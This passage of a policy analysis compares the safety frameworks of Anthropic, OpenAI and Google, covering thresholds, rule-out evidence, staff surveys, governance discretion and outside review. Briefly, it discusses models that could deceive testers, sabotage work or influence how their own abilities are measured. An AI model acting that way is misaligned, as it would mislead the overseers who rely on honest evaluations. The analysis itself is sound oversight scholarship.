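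The added sentence would also bind Google less than Anthropic's clause bound Anthropic, because Google's higher tier is more flexible. A model at a CCL needs either the recommended security level or another level that Google judges adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere. Version 2.0 went further and said that Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 did raise the recommended security for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. Anthropic had weakened its requirement to protect against insiders a year earlier.

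### The three frameworks side by side

The table gives each framework's general rule for moving a model into the higher tier. Anthropic's second policy came out in October 2024, but it appears in the 2025 row because it was in force that year.

| Framework | Trigger | Consequence | Exit | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2023–24 (1.0) | Model reaches a preset warning score | ASL-3 safeguards | Score below the preset line | Preset tests, approved by the board |
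| Anthropic 2025 (2.0 to 2.2) | Company can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold | ASL-3 safeguards, and a check that ASL-4 is unnecessary | Affirmative case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic 2026 (3.0 to 3.4) | No general rule for doubt | Risk Reports; ASL-3 protections continue for known weapons | None fixed; company must disclose lasting changes | Company; board and trust approve some reports |
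| OpenAI 2023–24 (beta) | Evidence or a forecast of a high or critical score | Tighter security; limits on release and development | Post-mitigation score of medium or below, for release | Chair of the Safety Advisory Group, in the worked example |
| OpenAI 2025 (version 2) | Finding that the model reaches High or Critical | Safeguards at High; halt at Critical | Scores below warning levels, or a finding of "not reached" | Safety Advisory Group |
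| OpenAI 2026 (version 2 still in force) | Same text; company reports also acting when it can't rule a threshold out | Same text; safeguards of the higher threshold in practice | None stated for precautionary cases | Safety Advisory Group |
| Google 2024 (1.0) | Model "passes" early-warning tests | Response plan; hold or further measures if safeguards aren't ready | None stated | No body named |
| Google 2025 (2.0 and 3.0) | Alert threshold for a plan; CCL for a safety case | Assessment and plan; safeguards at the CCL | Finding that the model is distant from the CCL or has not reached it | Named councils in 2.0; "appropriate governance function" in 3.0 |
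| Google 2026 (3.1) | Same, with TCLs added | Same, with lighter duties at TCLs | Same; Google may also update the alert threshold | "Appropriate governance function" |

Of the three developers in the table, only Anthropic moved from a rule-in to a rule-out standard. In 2023 it promised safeguards for models that tests had shown to be dangerous. The change came all at once in October 2024, when Anthropic extended that promise to any model that tests had not shown to be safe.

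OpenAI began treating models as High without a finding in mid-2025, but it didn't change its framework's text to match. If anything, the text became slightly less strict, because version 2 dropped the beta's stricter sentence about release.

Google's text doesn't fit the story either. In 2024 Google promised to apply safeguards against misuse to models that triggered an alert, but in 2025 it said only that most response plans would include them. On deceptive alignment, it adopted a presumption in February 2025 that a model belonged in the higher tier unless that tier could be ruled out, then dropped it in September. During those seven and a half months, two of the three developers had such wording somewhere in their frameworks, the most at any time, though one of the two tiers was empty.

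Anthropic removed its clause in 2026, and none of the three frameworks now has a general default to the higher tier. OpenAI continued to default to the higher tier in practice, and it explicitly justified doing so for Astra by saying it could not rule that tier out.

Rule-out language also remains in the definitions of three thresholds for AI systems acting against their overseers: Google's stealth TCL, Anthropic's sabotage threshold and the top loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's document for regulators. This is probably because a model that can deceive its testers could also hide the evidence that a rule-in policy requires. But these definitions usually lead to another assessment or a report, whereas Anthropic's old clause led to a fixed set of safeguards.

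## What evidence rules a threshold out

To keep a model in the ordinary tier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required an affirmative case with four parts: mapped threat models, tests for the skills those threats require, realistic elicitation, and a forecast covering the period until the next round of tests.

### What each showing can exclude

A threat model describes who the attackers are, how they would proceed, where they would get stuck without help, and what harm would follow. Developers can use it to decide which skills to test for. They can also use it to rule out a route that experts have examined and found hopeless, but not one that nobody has thought of, and no experiment can confirm that a list of dangers is complete. Secrecy makes threat modelling harder. Anthropic admitted in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that, for the upper weapons threshold,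 which concerns help to state programmes, it had a limited understanding of the attackers and the abilities they would need. This was partly because it could not access the information. It also left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency that shares only high-level results.

When a model fails a test, the developer has to rule out other causes, such as a broken tool or a grader that rejects correct answers, before concluding that the model lacks the skill. Anthropic found several such faults in its automated-research tests of Claude Opus 4.6 but judged that they didn't change the overall picture. It had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the evaluation software under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its abilities are measured, but it did not think this was a significant risk with Opus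 4.6.

The elicitation showing is supposed to establish that if a developer's testers couldn't get a model to do something, an attacker couldn't either. Anthropic tested versions of its models without safety training and generally counted the highest score that any version achieved. Results can still depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts. When Opus 4.6 was asked to make a piece of low-level code run faster, its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. Changing the scaffold therefore raised the model's apparent ability from about a day of expert work to more than a week.

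A forecast accounts only for the progress that the forecaster expects. A forecaster who had seen only the 190-fold result would have had to predict that a new scaffold would more than double it.

### What thirty failures establish

Suppose testers give a model a dangerous task thirty times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of thirty straight failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

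(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty failures in thirty attempts make it very unlikely that a model succeeds one time in five, but they are compatible with a success rate of about 9.5 per cent. At that rate, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.905¹⁰, or about 63 per cent, so the model would still be quite useful to a patient attacker.

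Adding trials lowers the upper bound slowly. It takes 299 straight failures to bring it down to 1 per cent, and ten attempts at that success rate would still produce at least one success almost 10 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that ten attempts had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a success, testers would need about 585 straight failures. A developer can run that many trials of an automated test, but not of one in which people spend weeks in a laboratory. Thirty trials is a realistic figure, since Anthropic ran that many for each of its automated-research evaluations of Opus 4.6.

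Ten attempts help an attacker only if they can recognise the one that worked. A hacker finds out quickly whether an exploit works, so the 63 per cent figure applies. Someone with ten laboratory protocols, nine of them wrong, might need months to find the correct one.

The calculation also assumes that the thirty attempts are independent. If the model fails because it lacks a tool or misreads the instructions, it will probably fail all thirty times for the same reason. Thirty runs then provide little more evidence than one. The bound applies only to the set-up that was tested, so thirty failures with the standard scaffold would have revealed little about the experimental one.

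### Failure at an easier task

Ruling a threshold out by proxy means showing that a model fails an easier task that any model past the threshold could do. In version 2.2, Anthropic used this method for both of its automated-research thresholds. It would consider a model below them if the model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because a model that can't do those tasks can't replace a researcher.

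Under version 2.2, by the time a model passed the proxy, the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, Anthropic would also aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, publish an update on its progress, and begin testing for the full threshold.

Anthropic had a second set of proxies for that purpose, mostly harder research tasks. The table shows how Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did on some of its proxies, including one for the upper weapons threshold. Failing to reach the level in the second column counted as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

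| Test | Level | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems (checkpoint test) | 22.5 of 45 | 21 | 21.2 |
| Suite of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up low-level code (best result) | 100-fold | 252-fold | 427-fold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 16.5-fold | 34-fold |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex tests) | 90% | 69% | 66% |
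| Short computational-biology tasks | Lower bound on each of 6 tasks | Reached on 3 | Reached on 6 |

Both models scored just below the checkpoint level on the hard software problems, the only checkpoint test Anthropic listed for them. Under a literal reading of its policy, Anthropic could have ruled out the research thresholds on that basis. It went on to test for the full threshold instead, which was the right choice because both models had passed most of the harder tests.

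Failing a proxy task rules out a threshold only if a model would need to master that task to reach the threshold. Anthropic estimates that the compiler would take an expert 40 hours, and both models fell well short. But many AI researchers never write a compiler, so a model could fail at this and still replace one of them. Failure at the suite of small research projects would have been better evidence, because Anthropic built it from work its own researchers do. Opus 4.5 passed that suite by 0.004, a margin small enough to be noise, but Anthropic treated the model as having passed.

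By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered most of its automated-research tests saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to help rule out a capability threshold.

### Biology and the "zone of ambiguity"

Quick biology tests were the first of Anthropic's tests that could no longer rule a threshold out. In one set, a model plans how to acquire a dangerous virus. A score below 50 per cent rules out the lower weapons threshold, a score above 80 per cent counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between means more testing is needed. Opus 4.5 scored 85 and 91 per cent on the two versions of the task. Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent on a set of virology questions where experts average 22 per cent. Anthropic was already unable to rule out the lower threshold with confidence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

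Scores like these left the models in the "zone of ambiguity", so Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get more evidence. Anthropic didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it, and the researchers thank Anthropic staff for help with its design and operation.

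The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves tasks that used non-pathogenic stand-ins and together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Nobody taught them to use the equipment or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

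Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots may have done anything from cutting people's chances of success by about three quarters to more than doubling them.

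Other results suggested that the chatbots helped a little. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the chatbot group than in the other group reached the step. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the interval around that estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, is also consistent with no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

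Whether such a trial rules a threshold out depends on how the threshold measures help. Heron's threshold was a gain of 25 percentage points. In this trial the difference between the groups was about −1 point, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7, so it would have comfortably ruled out that threshold. It would not have ruled out a threshold defined as doubling a novice's chances, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. Anthropic's actual threshold, the ability to "significantly help", could refer to either a percentage-point gain or a ratio.

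Even a clear result would have applied only to the models of mid-2025, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because participants often struggled to get accurate answers from the chatbots and more practised users might do better.

A second trial, conducted entirely on computers, gave almost the opposite impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Chatbots clearly help novices answer difficult questions, but nobody has shown that they help novices complete the full laboratory sequence.

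How reassuring this gap is depends on how much a lack of hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, hinders an attacker. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this barrier is weaker than safety assessments assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One determined man's success in chemistry is weak evidence for a general claim about biology, but a threshold for catastrophic weapons has to cover unusually determined people. Anthropic was itself unsure how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theoretical knowledge.

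For the upper weapons threshold, Anthropic relied more on expert trials. In one, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two results it would regard as an important signal: scores more than twice a control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. People using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

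For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the failure criterion from 4.5 failures to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in a real laboratory. This is reasonable, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But it allows later models to improve much further before their results count against a rule-out, and Anthropic made it just after a model had come close to the old level.

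### The staff surveys behind Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

With its automated-research tests saturated, Anthropic asked its own staff whether the models could replace an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic surveyed 18 technical employees about Opus 4.5, most of them among the 30 heaviest users within the company of Claude Code, its programming tool. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would count towards ruling the threshold out if fewer than half of them believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was less than threefold. None of the 18 believed it could, although two called it a near-complete replacement with significant caveats. The median estimate was a 100 per cent improvement, or a twofold boost.

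That standard was lenient, because the survey would have supported the conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold even if eight of the 18 respondents had believed that it had.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and set no standard in advance. It chose a wider range of staff this time because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

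Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. The company reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16. The original answers would have met the standard from the Opus 4.5 survey, though the questions were not identical.

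Respondents also reported that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic's records of internal use included a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence than the vote, because counterexamples can rule out a threshold for "fully" automating a job. But they show only what the model failed to do with the tools it had. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

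### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic also made it matter less whether a model had crossed the lower automated-research threshold. Past that threshold, version 2.2 required ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report, which would serve as that case, for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, and Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on 10 February 2026.

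Anthropic therefore did most of what the default would have required for Opus 4.6, while maintaining that the default did not apply. The main omission was the follow-up assessment against the next threshold, which is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The company had only preliminary measurements for that assessment.

This was a good solution, because a company that will write the report whatever it decides has less reason to decide in its own favour. It did not help with Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic wrote no separate report. The company relied instead on an earlier report about Claude Opus 4 and a preliminary audit, and was confident that it could make at least as strong an argument for the newer model. If the staff survey was wrong about Opus 4.5, Anthropic released a model past the threshold without the written case its policy required.

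The upper weapons threshold had no equivalent shortcut, although Anthropic described that rule-out too as less clear than it would have liked.

### The charge that nothing was ruled out

Several critics have objected that Anthropic's published evidence is too weak to show that its models are below these thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), complained that the company could no longer use its rule-out methods for automated research and went ahead with the release because of a staff survey. In the second part of his review, he called the release correct but warned that the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers about the next major model. He also considered every other developer's system worse.

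METR examined the survey most closely, using the questions, which Anthropic had not published. The lowest probability that respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40 per cent, the survey would have recorded 16 votes for "unlikely", but a 40 per cent chance of reaching the threshold does not rule it out in any ordinary sense. That chance might just meet the requirement in version 2.2 of the policy that a model be "unlikely" to reach a threshold, but the policy also required strong evidence that the skills were absent.

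METR had other complaints about the method. The survey began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher tier out or in, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, so nobody checked whether some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood the question. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly gave an answer below 50 per cent. METR, which has run a randomised trial of how AI affects programmers' productivity, also doubts that people judge such effects accurately.

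METR's remaining objection concerns the threshold itself, so a larger survey with better questions would not have met it. Showing that no model can fully automate a researcher's job does not rule out the danger of an enormous speed-up in AI progress. That speed-up might still happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the direction of research.

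METR nevertheless agreed that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science during months of public use. That is good evidence, but Anthropic could not have used the record of public use to decide which safeguards the model needed at launch.

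Anthropic has conceded much of this. It privately gave METR further evidence, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient. METR also expected Anthropic to correct its account of the respondent who never directly answered. Anthropic argues more broadly that it has run out of useful fixed tests, and that measuring how models affect real work may be cheaper and more accurate than building new ones. It also expects to rely more on expert judgement, as it already does for biology. By July 2026, its documentation for Claude Opus 5 included a section on the trajectory of its models' capabilities, which is closer to the leading indicators METR had asked for.

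Expert judgement can also rest on small samples. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's 2026 determination that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. It objected that the evaluations behind the determination may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. An expert's considered opinion is more informative than a single pass-or-fail trial. But if each of the three counted as one trial, and all three failed to get dangerous help from the model, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate would be 63 per cent.

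## Who decides, and how much discretion they keep

In all three frameworks, a person or committee at the company that built the model decides whether the evidence from experts and staff surveys is good enough.

### Executives, advisers and boards

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive the report, the internal feedback and the decision only afterwards.

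Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, approves decisions under it, proposes changes to it, receives reports that the company has broken it, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders. One person therefore helps to write, interpret, apply and police the rules, and has a founder's interest in the company's success.

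OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

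Google's framework has become less specific about who decides. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Since version 3.0, the framework has assigned the decision to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can't tell from it who accepted a given risk.

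None of the three companies gives outsiders a general right to see the evidence. OpenAI brings in independent testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask for an independent expert's opinion. Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. METR read an unredacted draft before writing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

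### Four ways to keep Heron in the ordinary tier

Suppose Heron's developer has a rule-out policy, and its chief executive would rather not pay for the higher tier. The trial found a gain of 13 points, with an interval from −10 to 37, and the threshold is 25.

The chief executive could judge the showing good enough, because the best estimate is well below 25 and the staff who used Heron were not impressed.

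The threshold refers to novices who can "complete" a laboratory plan, and the chief executive could also interpret this generously by ruling that a contaminated sample doesn't count. If that cut the successes from twelve to five in the Heron group and from eight to four in the other, the gain would shrink to about 3 points, with an interval from about −15 to 21. The developer would then have ruled the threshold out without running another experiment.

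The company could also raise the threshold from 25 points to 40, above the entire original interval. Or it could accept that Heron belongs in the higher tier but relax the safeguards, on the grounds that a rival already sells a similar model without them.

The frameworks leave room for all four ways of releasing a lightly protected model. The result for the public is the same each way, but some ways are easier to spot. A rewritten threshold appears in a changelog, while a generous reading of "complete" might appear only in an appendix, and a generous judgement might leave no public record.

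| Discretion | Anthropic (3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the evidence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate | "Holistic judgment" of all the evidence | Assessment "indicates" that the model has not reached a CCL |
| Interpreting the threshold | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and settles which models the framework covers | No interpreter named; "severe" left undefined |
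| Rewriting the threshold or policy | The two officers propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | Google may update an alert threshold after an alert |
| Relaxing safeguards because of competitors | Comparison with rivals can help justify going ahead | Safeguards can drop if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Security can match that of similar models elsewhere |

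Anthropic has the stricter rule on changing its policy, because its board must approve every change. OpenAI's leadership can change the Preparedness Framework through its ordinary process, although the board could presumably reverse the change.

### When a rival is less careful

Holding back a dangerous model does little good if a competitor releases an equally dangerous one the same week. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written clauses for this situation.

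OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is more protective. These conditions are serious, but the level of protection they require depends partly on the other developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could give up most of its own and still be more protective.

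When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without anyone formally invoking the competitor clause. This decision is not subject to the clause's conditions that OpenAI announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

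Anthropic's equivalent argument, which it calls a marginal risk analysis, is that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems impose anyway. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its Risk Report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Whether the argument plays "a major role" is a matter of judgment, but if it does, the two officers can't approve the report alone and also need approval from the board and the trust.

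Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. This is useful because a company could otherwise call a model low-risk when it only meant that the model was no riskier than its rivals' models. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

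### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that interpreting a threshold can be hard to distinguish from rewriting it. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could refer to the pace of model improvement or to the productivity of the researchers. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of improvement and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

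The two readings are far apart, and Cotra (2026) roughly estimates the gap in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing and better algorithms. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times, stressing that the figure is very uncertain.

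If the threshold referred to productivity, doubling it would have been enough to meet the threshold. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.5, months before publishing version 3.0, the median estimate was already a twofold boost. Such estimates are unreliable, but Anthropic might have already met the threshold on the day it published version 3.0. The reading it chose in April is more sensible, since the danger comes from models improving too fast for anyone to keep up, but it also kept the company below the threshold.

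Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing increases threefold and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, which together give nine times as much effective computing. At twice that rate, effective computing would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18 times.

In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold merely by keeping progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the trend shows no acceleration. Progress now has to be double both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without them, over at least three generations of models. It must also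 be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and likely that continuing the trend would bring still greater acceleration.

Anthropic narrowed the threshold because a steady trend might stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The same revision widened it in one respect, by letting the company count a doubling that it will "observe or expect", and that change mattered four months later.

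### The declaration of November 2026

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public, warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner compared the later versions and found that on 2 November the company added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That version still said the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 10 November the company removed that statement and announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations and overall pace "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

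METR had published its own findings five days before the declaration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

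METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

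A threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, and the estimate also depends on the baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4, possibly because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Anyone deciding whether Anthropic had doubled its pace would first have to choose a baseline, and a defensible choice could put the company either close to the threshold or far below it.

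The public version of the August Risk Report was more definite than the private one. It said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that in the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

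The published sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it made a close call look clear. METR did not claim that Anthropic had reached the wrong answer. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the redacted material, judged on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

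The declaration itself did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans measures at this threshold, such as central logs of all critical AI development, but it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its commitments to delay development also depend on firm evidence about its competitors, which it often will not have. The lack of an obligation to slow down probably made the declaration easier to make. Under the 2025 policy, a finding could have required safeguards that did not exist, so the two officers would have had a strong reason to avoid making one.

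### Whether outside review followed

Anthropic must get an external review if it heavily redacts a Risk Report on a model that it has concluded is past the threshold. The November declaration doesn't fit this condition neatly, because Anthropic's conclusion was about future models and its general rate of progress. It maintained that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. On a strict reading, no model meets the condition, so no review is due.

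But Anthropic's planned measures at the threshold include Risk Reports "subject to external review", and that plan does not depend on identifying a particular model. On this reading, the threshold can be met by expectation alone. The Responsible Scaling Officer chooses between the two readings.

No outside review of the declaration appears to have come out by early December. One would most naturally come with the next Risk Report, which is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic allows itself at most six months between reports, and a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), dates the previous one to 14 August.

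The reviews before the declaration show what outsiders can contribute and where Anthropic still controls the result. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had only the reviewers' word for this. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms they expected future reviews to replace.

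METR's November work had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

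If publishing the details really would speed up a dangerous race, that is a good reason to withhold them, but the same details would let outsiders judge how dangerous Anthropic's own pace is. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions also covered forecasts for future models, which matter especially here because Anthropic based its declaration partly on what it expected from such models. Outsiders can't dispute an unpublished forecast the way they can a benchmark trend, and Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

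### The case for leaving room

Developers have good reasons for wanting this much discretion. If Anthropic had been unable to revise its policy, it would have had to keep both the three-month testing interval that led to rushed work and the ambiguous sentence from February about two years of progress.

The words "or expect" also support discretion. Benchmarks measure research that has already happened, so a company that waits for a clear trend will learn about an acceleration after it has begun. Anthropic admitted that it had missed an acceleration this way. Forecasts are harder to check than benchmark scores, but a rule that accepted only scores would have made Anthropic wait longer.

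A similar defence of OpenAI's refusal to give its advisers a veto is that its leadership can act on a new danger without waiting for them to agree, whereas a committee that can block a release can also delay an urgent precaution.

These arguments justify flexible rules, but they don't justify letting the developer judge its own case. Anthropic more or less concedes this when it writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. No well-established organisations do this work yet, so Anthropic intends its own reviews as an experiment in that direction.

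### Boards, trustees and staff

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to demand outside reviews is a real check, since the reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. But the trust's independence is limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also considers the trust a good general governance body, but not a safety body.

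Employees may be a stronger check, because they see the most. Anthropic employees who receive the unredacted Risk Reports can object that the public version leaves out too much. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Since February 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework, and employees can request a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, within limits for sensitive information.

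These channels work best for reporting broken rules, such as a failure by Anthropic to send a Risk Report to the board. An employee whose only concern was that the two officers had been too easily convinced would have little to report, because the policy leaves that judgement to the officers. The yearly outside audit that Anthropic commissions is similarly limited, because it checks whether the company followed its procedures and not whether its decisions were right.

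### What the law adds

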